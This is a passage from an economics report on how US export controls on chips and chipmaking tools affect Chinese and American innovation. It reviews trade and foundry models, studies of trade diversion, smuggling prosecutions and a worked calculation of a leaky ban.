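|---|---|---|
| Target's research | +4.7% | +7.4% |
| Target's technology | −2.7% | +6.6% |
| Sender's research | −5.5% | −8.2% |
| Sender's technology | −1.9% | −7.4% |

In this model, importing less directly reduces the target's knowledge. Imports are only 10 per cent of the target's purchases but supply about a third of its knowledge. The shift away from imports lowers the target's technology by about 3.9 per cent, and the fall in the sender's research lowers it by another 1.7 per cent. The target's own extra research raises it by only 2.8 per cent.

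Other modelling choices can also produce a gain for the target. In *Trade Wars, Technology and Productivity* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), a tariff war leads a poorer country to take over more stages of production, including more advanced ones. It trades less, but it uses better technology and its average productivity rises.

### Evidence for the two effects

Economists have some evidence for both effects. On market size, *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that greater exposure to American import tariffs reduced Chinese patent filings. Tariffs shrink the market for Chinese goods, whereas export controls expand it, so the result supports the market-size effect but does not test export controls directly.

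*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) measured knowledge flows by comparing patent applications between the two countries with applications to and from other countries. In the technologies affected by American tariffs, US applications in China fell by 40 per cent relative to those from elsewhere. Chinese applications in the United States fell by 30 per cent, then by a further 10 per cent over the next 20 months. Part of this decline probably reflects lost business rather than reduced learning.

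Ma and colleagues also check their model against China's opening to trade by simulating the fall in trade barriers between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s, around the time China joined the World Trade Organization. In the simulation, Chinese sectors that faced more import competition increased their research more slowly but improved their technology faster. Separate studies of Chinese companies had found both patterns, and the model reproduces them together only if it includes both research and diffusion. The check tests only the directions of the two effects, not their sizes, and the net effect of an export control depends on the sizes.

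### A tax on dual-use exports to China

To model the export controls, Ma and colleagues start from the world economy of 2015 to 2019 and impose an American export tax of 30 or 100 per cent on six sectors that make dual-use goods. They run the simulation with the full model, with research held fixed, and with technology held fixed.

| Change in real income | China, 30% tax | US, 30% tax | China, 100% tax | US, 100% tax |
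|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | −0.39% | −0.06% | −0.82% | −0.05% |
| Research fixed | −0.42% | −0.04% | −0.83% | −0.06% |
| Technology fixed | −0.03% | −0.01% | −0.04% | −0.03% |

At China's 2022 GDP, a loss of 0.39 per cent is about $70 billion a year. More than nine tenths of this loss comes from lower technology. The research response recovers only 0.03 percentage points under the 30 per cent tax and 0.01 under the 100 per cent tax.

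The trade-share formula helps to explain why more than tripling the tax only doubles China's loss. With everything else unchanged, a 30 per cent tax cuts sales of American electronics in China by about 76 per cent relative to other suppliers' sales, and a 100 per cent tax cuts them by 98 per cent. The knowledge that arrives with those goods falls by about 35 per cent under the lower tax and 68 per cent under the higher one.

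These large cuts in trade also explain why the United States loses income here but gained in the example with two equal countries. A large tax leaves little trade to tax, while a small one raises revenue because most trade continues. The difference between the two American losses, 0.06 and 0.05 per cent, is too small to support Ma and colleagues' suggestion that it offers an economic reason for stricter controls.

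Diffusion also accounts for most of China's loss in broader simulations. When the study adds a 30 per cent American tariff on Chinese goods and a 10 per cent Chinese tariff in return, China loses 1.26 per cent of real income and the United States gains 0.62 per cent. Without diffusion, China loses 0.21 per cent and the United States gains 0.29 per cent. In the model, about four fifths of China's gains from foreign trade come from imported knowledge, so any large interruption would greatly reduce its real income.

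In their June 2026 revision of the paper, Ma, Wang and Zhu check the model against the American export controls and again find that the controls slow technological progress in both countries.

### Why research falls in Chinese electronics

The totals hide large differences between sectors. Each cell in the table gives the change under the 30 per cent tax, followed by the change under the 100 per cent tax.

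| Controlled sector | Chinese research (%) | Chinese technology (%) | US research (%) | US technology (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | +0.8 / +1.0 | −0.9 / −1.8 | −2.2 / −2.3 | −0.4 / −0.4 |
| Rubber and plastics | 0.0 / 0.0 | −1.2 / −2.4 | −0.5 / −0.5 | −0.2 / −0.2 |
| Computers and electronics | −1.2 / −2.5 | −2.2 / −4.6 | −1.1 / −1.0 | −0.1 / +0.3 |
| Electrical equipment | 0.0 / −0.1 | −1.1 / −2.4 | −1.0 / −1.2 | −0.2 / 0.0 |
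| Machinery | +0.4 / +0.6 | −0.7 / −1.6 | −2.0 / −2.6 | −0.4 / −0.4 |
| Other transport equipment | +7.2 / +7.8 | +0.8 / −0.7 | −4.2 / −4.4 | −0.8 / −0.8 |

Chinese research rises in chemicals, machinery and other transport equipment, the same direction as the firm-level response to the 2007 rule. The largest increase is in other transport equipment, which includes aircraft. American producers hold a large share of that market in China, so Chinese companies have many sales to gain.

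But in computers and electronics, the sector that contains chips, research falls along with technology. Ma and colleagues do not explain this exception. Chinese electronics companies sell all over the world, so a likely reason is that losing American knowledge and components raises their costs in every market, while the controls protect them only at home and only from American competitors. If they lose more sales abroad than they gain at home, they do less research. The controls can therefore reduce the incentive for research in the industry they are meant to slow, although the market-size effect alone would increase it.

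The sector's technology loss raises production costs modestly. A 4.6 per cent fall in *T* raises average production costs by about 0.9 per cent, and a 2.2 per cent fall raises them by about 0.4 per cent. Using the sector's own estimate of ν reduces the loss under the 30 per cent tax from 2.2 to 1.5 per cent of *T*.

American electronics technology rises only slightly under the higher tax, so the technology gap in that sector widens. Ma and colleagues emphasise that both sides lose, but while this holds for most of the controlled sectors, it does not clearly hold for electronics, the most important sector for this report.

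### What policy would serve the United States best?

Ma and colleagues also calculate which American taxes and subsidies on trade with China would raise American income the most. These policies are nearly the opposite of an export control. The United States would subsidise electronics exports to China by 65.4 per cent, so Chinese buyers would pay about a third of the normal price, and put a 166 per cent tariff on electronics imported from China. Both measures enlarge the market for American companies, which then do much more research.

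| American policy | Export tax on electronics | US real income | China's real income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trade policy | −65.4% | +3.95% | +6.49% |
| Best trade policy, research fixed | −10.4% | +0.35% | −0.12% |
| Best trade policy with subsidies for US production | −0.1% | +11.58% | +6.97% |
| Trade policy that also aims to lower China's income | +500% | +1.43% | −1.05% |

A negative tax in the table is a subsidy. The American government has little reason to subsidise exports if it can pay its producers directly, because production subsidies encourage research without making goods cheap for foreigners.

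These effects are so large that they are hard to believe. Under the first policy, American electronics research rises by 375 per cent, far beyond anything in the data used for the estimates. With ξ at 0.9, an industry can expand its research nearly fivefold before diminishing returns slow it much. A lower ξ would probably shrink both the subsidy and the gain.

In the last row, the American government gives China's income a weight of −0.1, so it would give up 0.1 per cent of American income to lower China's by 1 per cent. It then taxes exports from electronics and several other sectors at 500 per cent, the highest rate the study allows, but still subsidises exports of chemicals, pharmaceuticals and machinery.

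At that weight, the subsidy policy is actually the better choice. It scores 3.95 − 0.1 × 6.49 = 3.30, while the restrictive policy scores 1.43 + 0.1 × 1.05 = 1.54. Restriction scores higher only if the government gives China's income a negative weight of at least a third. Ma and colleagues searched for the best policies numerically, and such a search can find a good policy but miss a better one. The last row is more useful as an estimate of what restriction costs, about 2.5 per cent of American income compared with the best policy.

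A government that cares about its technological lead might not choose restriction either. Under the subsidy policy, electronics technology rises by 105 per cent in the United States and 49 per cent in China, so the ratio of US to Chinese technology grows by 38 per cent. Under the restrictive policy, that ratio grows by 16 per cent. In this model, restriction makes sense only for a government that wants to hold down Chinese technology itself.

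### Two other models of lost knowledge

Góes and Bekkers (2023), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, use Buera and Oberfield's idea to study a split of the world economy into a Western and an Eastern bloc. Companies learn from their suppliers, but nobody decides how much research to do, so the model has diffusion without the market-size effect. They chose the strength of diffusion that best reproduced the growth of ten regions between 2004 and 2019. In their equations, knowledge rises with trade shares to the power 0.56, compared with 0.307 in the Ma–Wang–Zhu model and 0.4 in Buera and Oberfield's. If trade between the blocs almost ends, real income by 2040 is 8 to 12 per cent lower in the Eastern regions and 1 to 8 per cent lower in the Western ones. Poorer regions lose most because they have more to learn. India loses 1 to 2 per cent without diffusion,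 and diffusion adds another 7 to 10. A split limited to electronic equipment lowers real income by 0.4 to 1.9 per cent. China's electronics productivity falls about as much as in the full split, but its other sectors are largely unaffected. These estimates may be too high, because Góes and Bekkers attribute to trade some growth that had other causes, such as better schools.

Companies also move technology abroad by investing there. *Impact of Technological Decoupling between the United States and China* (Jinji and Ozawa, 2024) models this route. Each country builds up "technology capital", such as designs and patents, which companies can use in several countries at once. A number between zero and one sets how much of one country's technology capital another can use, so a government can restrict technology without restricting goods. Using data for 89 countries, the paper finds that the United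 States, China and the world as a whole lose from decoupling. According to ITIF's summary, *US export controls reduce foreign direct investment by 13 percent* (2024), restrictions on trade lower welfare by 0.08 per cent in the United States and 0.27 per cent in China, while restrictions on technology lower it by 0.33 per cent in the United States and 0.13 per cent in China. The country with more technology to offer can lose more from restricting it, because it gives up what foreigners would pay to use it.

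### What the simulations leave out

Ma and colleagues compare two long-run situations and do not calculate the transition between them, but their technology equation implies that it would be very slow. Technology in the model is a stock of past ideas that never wears out, so a lower flow of new ideas only gradually reduces it below the level it would otherwise have reached. Suppose the flow normally grows by 1.18 per cent a year, the rate Góes and Bekkers assume for new ideas, and a control lowers it by a constant percentage. Only about 11 per cent of the long-run loss would then appear in the first ten years, and half would appear after nearly 60 years. The long-run fall of 4.6 per cent in Chinese electronics technology would be about 0.5 per cent after a decade. Chip technology actually becomes obsolete quickly, so the adjustment is probably faster than this, but the model gives no basis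 for a forecast for 2030.

In the model, technology's long-run growth rate equals the population growth rate, regardless of government policy. An export control can therefore leave China's technology permanently below the level it would otherwise have reached, but the gap cannot keep growing forever. This assumption limits both the possible damage from controls and the possible benefit of a surge in Chinese research.

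The model groups phones, chips and measuring instruments into a single sector. A tax on the whole sector covers far more trade than the chip controls do, which exaggerates the loss. But American goods in such a broad category are easy to replace, while advanced AI chips are not, which understates the loss. The average result for electronics may therefore be too high or too low for leading-edge chips.

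The actual controls are bans, which raise no revenue and cut off all the knowledge that comes with the banned goods. In the simulation, about a third of that knowledge still arrives after a 100 per cent tax on electronics. The simulation also lets China turn freely to other suppliers, which the foreign direct product rule often prevents. The 30 per cent tax raises real income in South Korea and Taiwan by 0.11 per cent each.

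The simulations also leave out Chinese industrial policy, although it was one of the causes of the conflict. *Trade Wars and Industrial Policy along the Global Value Chains* (Ju, Ma and colleagues, 2021), which Zhu and Wang wrote with two co-authors, argued that the first American tariffs of 2018 were aimed at China's industrial policy rather than at imports as such. In the 2025 model, Chinese research changes only when sales do. If Beijing pays for more research, the loss of technology could be fairly easy to reverse. In the earlier example where each country makes 90 per cent of what it buys, domestic research supplies about two thirds of the target country's knowledge. At that share, Chinese electronics companies could make up a 4.6 per cent loss of technology with about 8 per cent more research.

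That calculation assumes that extra research can replace any kind of imported knowledge, which is doubtful for a chip factory without lithography machines.

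## Models of chip factories: competition on a technology ladder and learning by producing

The Ma–Wang–Zhu model treats electronics as a single sector, so it doesn't model competition between chip factories. The few companies that make advanced chips usually have to master one generation of manufacturing before they attempt the next. *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024) models this race between foundries. In its simulations, keeping foreign foundries out of China can give SMIC more reason to do research. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) studies how chipmakers' costs fall as they gain experience, and finds that part of this experience comes from other countries. Neither paper simulates the American export controls, so applying their results to the controls requires some inference.

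### One step at a time

More than 90 per cent of the upgrades in Miao's data, which begin in 2003, moved a foundry up by one node. SMIC is one of the exceptions. It jumped from 28 to 14 nanometres and from 14 to 7, but it had about 5 per cent or less of total capacity at those nodes.

Latecomers also earn less, because the price of chips at a given node drops quickly after launch while the cost of building a factory for that node stays about the same. Of the four largest dedicated foundries, only TSMC has consistently made an operating profit.

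Miao's model covers TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries, UMC and SMIC. The state of the industry at the start of each quarter consists of the leading node, how long it has been on sale, and how many generations each company is behind. Each quarter has four stages.

1. The model randomly selects one company, which can try to move up one node. It chooses a research effort *d*, which costs *c* × *d* and succeeds with probability *d*/(1 + *d*).
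2. Companies decide how much capacity to build for each node they have mastered, and whether to put it in the United States, China or the rest of the world.
3. Trade between the three regions stops with probability ψ. If it continues, a company can sell anywhere from any factory. If it stops, a company can sell only in regions where it has a factory.
4. Companies sell their output at prices that clear the market.

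The research cost *c* rises by 28.8 per cent with each node. A follower pays only a fraction γ of what the leader would pay to develop the same node, because some of the leader's knowledge spills over to it.

Let *G* be the increase in a company's expected present and future profits if it moves up a node, and β the discount factor for waiting a quarter. The company chooses *d* to maximise β*G* × *d*/(1 + *d*) − *c* × *d*, which gives

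*d* = √(β*G*/*c*) − 1

If β*G* is less than *c*, the company does no research. If β*G* is four times *c*, its effort is 1 and its chance of success is 50 per cent. Doubling the gain *G* raises that chance to 65 per cent, but if the research cost *c* also triples, the chance falls to 39 per cent. Research therefore increases only if a policy raises *G* by a larger percentage than *c*.

*G* depends on what rivals do, since a new node is worth less if competitors reach it too. In equilibrium, each company has a plan that covers every possible state of the industry, and none can raise its expected profits by changing its plan while the others keep theirs. Miao finds these plans by working backwards from a final quarter in 2059.

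### What the estimates can support

Miao estimated the research costs from the dates on which the five foundries moved up between 2010 and 2023. Frequent upgrades by the leader imply low research costs, and frequent upgrades by followers imply large spillovers. The best estimate is that followers pay 22 per cent of the leader's cost, but the 95 per cent interval is 7 to 92 per cent. With data on only five companies over 56 quarters, Miao can hardly distinguish very large spillovers from very small ones. Research subsidies would also help a follower move up faster, so the estimated spillovers may include the effect of some government support.

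Miao first used the model to evaluate the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that subsidises domestic chip factories. Welfare here means the benefit to American chip buyers minus the cost of the subsidy. If trade has a 20 per cent chance of stopping in any quarter, the best permanent subsidy covers 16.7 per cent of factory investment and raises welfare by 3.5 per cent. If the chance is 35 per cent, the best rate is the Act's 25 per cent, which raises welfare by 6 per cent.

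About 85 per cent of the gain at the lower risk comes from more capacity at home, and the rest from faster innovation. A 25 per cent American subsidy would also raise the welfare of chip buyers elsewhere by 4.6 per cent, mostly through innovation. But even a 20 per cent quarterly risk means trade stops every 15 months on average, which seems frequent for a complete halt.

### Keeping foreign foundries out of China

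The CHIPS Act also restricts the companies it subsidises from expanding in China. Miao simulates these "guardrails" by barring TSMC and Samsung from building factories there and, in some runs, by reducing the spillovers that SMIC receives. The simulations start in early 2024, when TSMC and Samsung are at 3 nanometres and SMIC is two generations behind at 7. They include a 25 per cent subsidy in the United States and none in China.

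| Chance that trade stops each quarter | Can TSMC and Samsung build in China? | SMIC's research cost | SMIC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | Unchanged | Limited |
| 100% | Yes | Unchanged | Very little |
| 100% | No | Unchanged | Moves up |
| 100% | No | Tripled | Stops |

When trade stops and foreign foundries have no factories in China, SMIC has the whole Chinese market to itself. Even at a 20 per cent risk of trade stopping, the guardrails increase *G*, SMIC's gain from reaching 5 nanometres, by 113 per cent. Its research cost would have to rise to 2.13 times the original level to cancel this out. But SMIC still makes limited progress at that risk, because TSMC and Samsung can export to China most of the time. This makes *G* very small without the guardrails, so even a large percentage increase has little effect.

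The simulations without any trade are the closest to a ban on chip sales to China. Miao notes that the American controls push the risk facing China towards the higher end. But Miao estimates China's share of world demand, 22 per cent, from sales of phones, tablets and personal computers, while the controls mainly cover AI chips and chips for listed companies such as Huawei. Foreign foundries can still supply most Chinese phone and computer makers, so SMIC's gain in the simulation is probably too large for those products, though the model also leaves out the growing demand for AI chips.

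Like Funke and Wende's model, Miao's lets Chinese chipmakers buy any machine they need. Zhuo and Tiew point out in *Industrial Policy and High-Tech Manufacturing* that Miao's foundries can adjust their capacity freely. A real foundry that suddenly gains customers may wait years for new factories, and the equipment controls can make the wait much longer.

This result also depends on where γ falls within its wide interval. If SMIC pays 22 per cent of the leader's research cost, losing all spillovers would multiply its cost by about 4.5, more than enough to stop it in the simulation. If it already pays 92 per cent, losing them would raise its cost by only 9 per cent. Reduced spillovers alone would then be unlikely to stop SMIC, although the other parameters would have to be re-estimated to simulate that case.

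### How costs fall with production

Miao's model leaves out learning by producing, partly because foundries keep their yields secret. Engineers improve the process as they run it, so costs fall as output accumulates. A standard learning curve is

*c* = *c*₀ × *Q*^(−*b*)

where *Q* is cumulative output, *c* is the cost of a unit, and *c*₀ is the cost of the first unit. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts the unit cost by 20 per cent, the learning rate is 20 per cent and *b* is 0.32. A wafer (the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts chips) that costs $1,000 after the first 100,000 wafers would then cost $800 after 200,000 and $640 after 400,000.

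Suppose a Chinese factory has made 100,000 wafers and expects to make another 100,000 next year. If a ban on foreign chips doubles next year's sales, the factory's cumulative output reaches 300,000 instead of 200,000, and its cost per wafer falls to $702 instead of $800. Protected demand can therefore improve a company's technology even if the company spends nothing more on research.

Goldberg and colleagues estimated learning curves from a survey of wafer prices between 2004 and 2019. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers that foundries made for chip designers without factories. It records the country of the foundry but not its name, so the study treats each country as a single producer. In place of *Q*, it uses a broader measure of experience:

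*H* = 1 + own output + α × own output of other technologies + μ × other countries' output

All outputs are cumulative, and the first and last are for the same technology. The table shows how the learning rate, now measured per doubling of *H*, changes with what counts as experience.

| What counts as experience | Learning rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own output of the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
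| Also own output of other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

In the last version, α is 0.18 and μ is 0.14, so each wafer a foundry makes adds as much experience as five to six of its own wafers made with other technologies, or about seven foreign wafers of the same technology.

### Identifying learning from entry prices

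The evidence that foundries learn from foreign producers' experience comes mainly from latecomers' entry prices. When Chinese foundries began selling 90-nanometre wafers, they charged much less than Taiwanese and Japanese foundries had at launch. Chinese prices then fell slowly, while the leaders' early prices had fallen fast. Both patterns would make sense if Chinese foundries benefited from the leaders' experience as well as their own, because they could then start with lower costs and have less left to learn. If they could learn only from their own output, the slow decline would suggest that they learned little.

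Goldberg and colleagues have to infer costs from prices, which also depend on competition. Foundries may sell cheaply at first to gain experience. Morris Chang, who later founded TSMC, did this at Texas Instruments in the late 1960s by cutting prices every quarter. Goldberg and colleagues allow for this behaviour, and their estimated learning rate stays between 22 and 23 per cent under three assumptions about competition.

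A low entry price could also reflect a subsidy. The study accounts for subsidies that lower a country's costs by a constant percentage, but a subsidy that is large at launch and then fades would look like imported learning. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule this out for China, although they found the same pattern among latecomers from other countries.

The learning rate is less certain than its interval implies. An earlier version of the paper, *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, October 2025), put it at 44 per cent, with an interval of 21 to 60 per cent. Four doublings of experience would cut costs to 10 per cent of their original level at that rate, and to 36 per cent at the newer one. The earlier estimate of μ was also lower, at 0.05, so one of a foundry's own wafers contributed as much to its learning as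 20 foreign ones. Both versions find statistically significant learning across borders.

### Domestic output against foreign experience

The 2026 estimates allow a rough comparison between the gain from protected demand and the loss of foreign knowledge. Suppose a Chinese foundry has made 1 million wafers of one technology and foreign foundries have made 20 million. Without an export control, the Chinese foundry would make another 1 million over the next few years and the foreign foundries another 10 million. The table applies the estimated equation to this hypothetical case, ignoring other technologies. Where learning from abroad stops, the Chinese foundry keeps what it has learned but gains nothing from new foreign output.

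| Case | Extra Chinese output (millions) | Is learning from abroad still possible? | Final unit cost (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1 | Yes | 84 |
| Protected demand only | 2 | Yes | 79 |
| Lost spillovers only | 1 | No | 92 |
| Both | 2 | No | 86 |
| Both, with stronger demand | 4 | No | 77 |

In this example, the foundry would have to make about 2.4 million new wafers instead of 1 million to make up for the lost spillovers. In general, a foundry needs to make about one extra wafer of its own for every seven foreign wafers it can no longer learn from.

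Whether the controls stop this learning depends on how knowledge travels. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that chip designers and toolmakers such as ASML carry it from one foundry to another. For example, an improvement that ASML develops with TSMC may reach other foundries through later machines or technical advice. In that case, the equipment controls would cut off much of this knowledge at advanced nodes. If foundries instead learn mainly by hiring experienced foreign engineers, the controls would stop less of the learning. Goldberg and colleagues cannot distinguish between these explanations.

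History suggests that foreign partners matter most when an industry is young. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Taiwan's government developed its first processes with the American company RCA, then passed them to private firms through licences and through spin-offs such as UMC and TSMC. Three South Korean conglomerates formed 22 technology alliances between 1983 and 1985, mostly with American companies. China also sought foreign partners, but until the 2010s its home market was too small to persuade many of them to share technology. That market has since become much more attractive, but export controls can prevent foreign companies from sharing technology even when they want to.

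### When lost tools matter more than new customers

The benefit of protected demand is most likely to outweigh the harm from tool restrictions at older nodes, where Chinese foundries depend less on restricted tools and can turn extra orders into output. Some of what they learn from this production carries over to newer technologies. TSMC, for example, has told investors that its improved 7-nanometre process would build on what it learned from the original one. A boom in simple chips, like the one that Funke and Wende's model predicts, could therefore help Chinese foundries make more advanced ones.

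At an advanced node, lacking a single machine can stop a foundry's research, however many customers it has. Suppose a foundry cannot make 5-nanometre chips without a machine that nobody will sell to it. Its research cost for that step is then the cost of developing the machine or finding a way to do without it. If this cost exceeds β*G*, the foundry stops research on the step. Without the machine or a substitute, it also cannot gain experience by making 5-nanometre chips.

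In Miao's model, a foundry has to complete each step before it tries the next, so blocking one step also blocks every later node. Blocking a step also makes the earlier ones less valuable, since part of the reward for reaching 7 nanometres is the chance to go on to 5. A control on one essential machine can therefore do more damage than a general rise in costs. But if the foundry finds a workable substitute for that machine, research on all the later nodes becomes worthwhile again.

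### Why leaving the frontier is hard to reverse

GlobalFoundries and UMC both gave up on 7-nanometre chips in 2018. Miao explains such exits with a simpler model of two companies, in which only the one with the better technology earns a profit. Both companies do the most research when their technologies are close. If the gap grows past a certain size, the follower stops doing research, because it would have to pay for several upgrades before earning anything. A subsidy covering half of the follower's investment costs helps if the gap is small, but has little effect if it is large.

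The leader also keeps advancing. Suppose it moves ahead one node every two years, and a follower two nodes behind advances one every 18 months. The follower gains one node every six years, so it needs 12 years to catch up, and each new node costs more than the last. Meanwhile, the leader builds experience at nodes the follower has not reached. A delay of a few years can therefore end a company's attempt to compete at the frontier, even if the government later lifts the controls that caused it.

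But permanent exit is partly an assumption in Miao's model, which doesn't let a company resume upgrading once it is three generations behind. Miao based this rule on foundries that had to compete with TSMC for customers. A Chinese foundry whose customers cannot buy from TSMC can still earn money from a node that is three generations old, and the state may pay for the next upgrade even if the foundry alone would not. The controls make it harder for Chinese foundries to reach the frontier, but they also remove the competition that drove GlobalFoundries and UMC to stop upgrading.

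## Third countries: other suppliers, smuggled chips and rented computing

Protected demand helps a Chinese chipmaker only if its customers lose access to foreign products. Leakage can preserve that access in three ways. Suppliers outside the United States can sell close substitutes, resellers can smuggle controlled chips into China, and Chinese companies can rent controlled chips in foreign data centres.

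Substitute machines from third countries help Chinese chip factories but take sales from Chinese toolmakers. Smuggled and rented chips both help Chinese AI developers but take sales from Chinese chip designers. Unlike smuggled chips, rented chips never enter China, so Chinese engineers cannot take them apart.

### Chipmaking machines from Europe and Japan

Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, found that China bought far more chipmaking equipment from other countries after the United States tightened its controls. Their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre uses monthly exports from the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia between January 2017 and August 2024. It covers 32 customs codes for chips, equipment, wafers and other inputs. The study uses a difference-in-differences method, comparing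 sales of controlled products to China with sales of other products and sales to other countries, before and after the American controls of June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023.

Equipment exports to China from outside the United States rose by an average of 66.2 per cent, or about $11.45 billion a year. By contrast, affected firms' total imports of controlled goods fell after the 2007 rule.

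In *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, Hayakawa (2024) obtained different results using a gravity equation, the standard statistical model of trade between pairs of countries. The data cover monthly exports of 672 machinery and electronics products from 36 countries to 190 countries between January 2018 and September 2023. Hayakawa estimated the effects on export value, quantity and unit price separately.

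| Exports to China | Bonnet and colleagues | Hayakawa |
|---|---|---|
| US chips | −21% | Processors fell after October 2022 |
| US equipment | No significant change | Fell after October 2022 |
| European equipment | EU: +139% | Netherlands: fell |
| Japanese equipment | +65% | No significant change |
| Taiwanese chips | Fell | No significant change in the main category |
| South Korean chips | Did not fall | Memory chips fell |

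The studies disagree about European machines partly because they cover different periods. Dutch exports began to climb steeply only in May 2023, near the end of Hayakawa's data. The European Commission study finds that equipment exports increase about eight months after a new control. The increase is 28 per cent for the controls of October 2022 and 74.2 per cent for those of November 2023, which came after Hayakawa's data end.

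The two studies also treat Chinese demand differently. Hayakawa's equation for American exports includes a constant for each combination of importing country, product and month. This absorbs any general rise in China's demand for machines, so the estimate measures whether American companies' sales fell relative to those of other suppliers. Bonnet and colleagues' equation has no such constant. If Chinese companies were buying more machines from everyone, its estimates would include the extra European sales as an effect of the controls and could hide a relative loss by American companies.

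Such a boom probably did occur. Chinese chip production capacity grew during these years, and Bonnet and colleagues think long-planned industrial policy supported the growth. Chinese foundries also had a reason to buy Dutch and Japanese machines early, because both governments introduced their own restrictions in 2023. The 66 per cent increase therefore probably overstates trade diversion.

Diversion may also involve less advanced products. Hayakawa found that the number of Dutch machines sold to China fell after the United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, and that their average price fell after October 2022. The lower average price could mean that Chinese factories were buying simpler machines.

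The 21 per cent fall in American chip exports covers both controlled AI chips and ordinary ones that are still legal to sell, because customs codes combine them. The fall in controlled chips alone must have been much larger. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that an export tax of roughly 4 to 7 per cent would have reduced American chip sales by the same amount.

Machines from Europe and Japan also bring foreign know-how to Chinese foundries. China would lose more if these suppliers withdrew too, as in the joint ban Funke and Wende consider. Such a ban is harder to arrange for common machines, which many companies make, than for ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

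### Smuggled chips: estimates and cases

Estimates of smuggling are much less reliable than trade statistics because smugglers hide their cargo from customs. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), an engineering paper about locating chips, cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. The paper gives no range for this estimate and does not explain the method behind it. If that rate continued for a year and each chip cost $30,000, smugglers would move about 130,000 chips, but both assumptions are guesses.

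Criminal cases give some idea of the scale of smuggling, though they include only shipments that investigators discovered. In August 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with exporting controlled Nvidia chips to China between October 2022 and July 2025. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, prosecutors say the goods in both cases passed through Singapore and Malaysia.

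*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses another 2026 indictment. Prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the American server maker Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, conspired to smuggle chips to China.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company and major Nvidia customer, is at an earlier stage. American officials opened an investigation in 2024 after seeing signs that Megaspeed might have sent restricted chips to China, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed the chief executive.

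On 23 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The decision cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any diversion took place (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). American and Singaporean investigations were still open when the bureau acted (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026).

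The bureau has limited means to find and stop smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. They think it would still be short of money with the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for fiscal year 2027. The law also makes it hard to assign responsibility. Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they had "knowledge" of a planned diversion. Foreign resellers are liable, but American officials usually need another government's help to inspect their records.

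### A leaky ban as a price premium

Smugglers charge enough to cover their costs and the risk of punishment. If chips can still be smuggled in, a ban therefore acts like a surcharge on foreign chips, and stricter enforcement raises the surcharge.

Suppose that foreign chips make up 80 per cent of Chinese spending on chips before a control, and that the trade elasticity is 5.38, the electronics value in the Ma–Wang–Zhu model. If the premium is π, that model's trade-share formula gives

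foreign share = 0.8 × (1 + π)^(−5.38) / [0.8 × (1 + π)^(−5.38) + 0.2]

With a premium of 30 per cent, the 0.8 in the formula shrinks to 0.195, while the domestic suppliers' 0.2 does not change. The foreign share therefore falls from 80 per cent to 0.195/0.395, or about 49 per cent. The strength of foreign knowledge diffusion changes by the ratio of the new foreign share to the old one, raised to the power 0.307. It therefore falls to (0.49/0.80)^0.307, or about 0.86, of its former value.

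| Policy | Foreign share | Domestic share | Foreign knowledge (no control = 1) | Average cost of chips (no control = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 80% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Leaky ban, 30% premium | 49% | 51% | 0.86 | 1.19 |
| Leaky ban, 100% premium | 9% | 91% | 0.51 | 1.33 |
| Complete ban | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1.35 |

Leakage weakens both effects of the ban. With a 30 per cent premium, Chinese buyers still get about half as many foreign chips as before, and most of the foreign knowledge reaches China. But Chinese chip companies gain only 31 percentage points of the market, instead of 80 without leakage, so they have less reason to do research.

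These two effects weaken at different rates. At a premium of 100 per cent, domestic companies have nearly the whole market, but half of the foreign knowledge still flows. Making the ban complete would add little to domestic sales and cut off the remaining knowledge. A leaky ban could therefore produce faster Chinese innovation than either free trade or a complete ban.

The next table shows the results of testing this with the small model of innovation from the first section, assuming that the value of an innovation rises in proportion to domestic companies' sales. Progress without a control is set to 100.

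| Policy | Progress if 80% of knowledge came from abroad | Progress if 90% came from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 100 | 100 |
| Leaky ban, 30% premium | 120 | 103 |
| Leaky ban, 100% premium | 132 | 91 |
| Complete ban | 100 | 50 |

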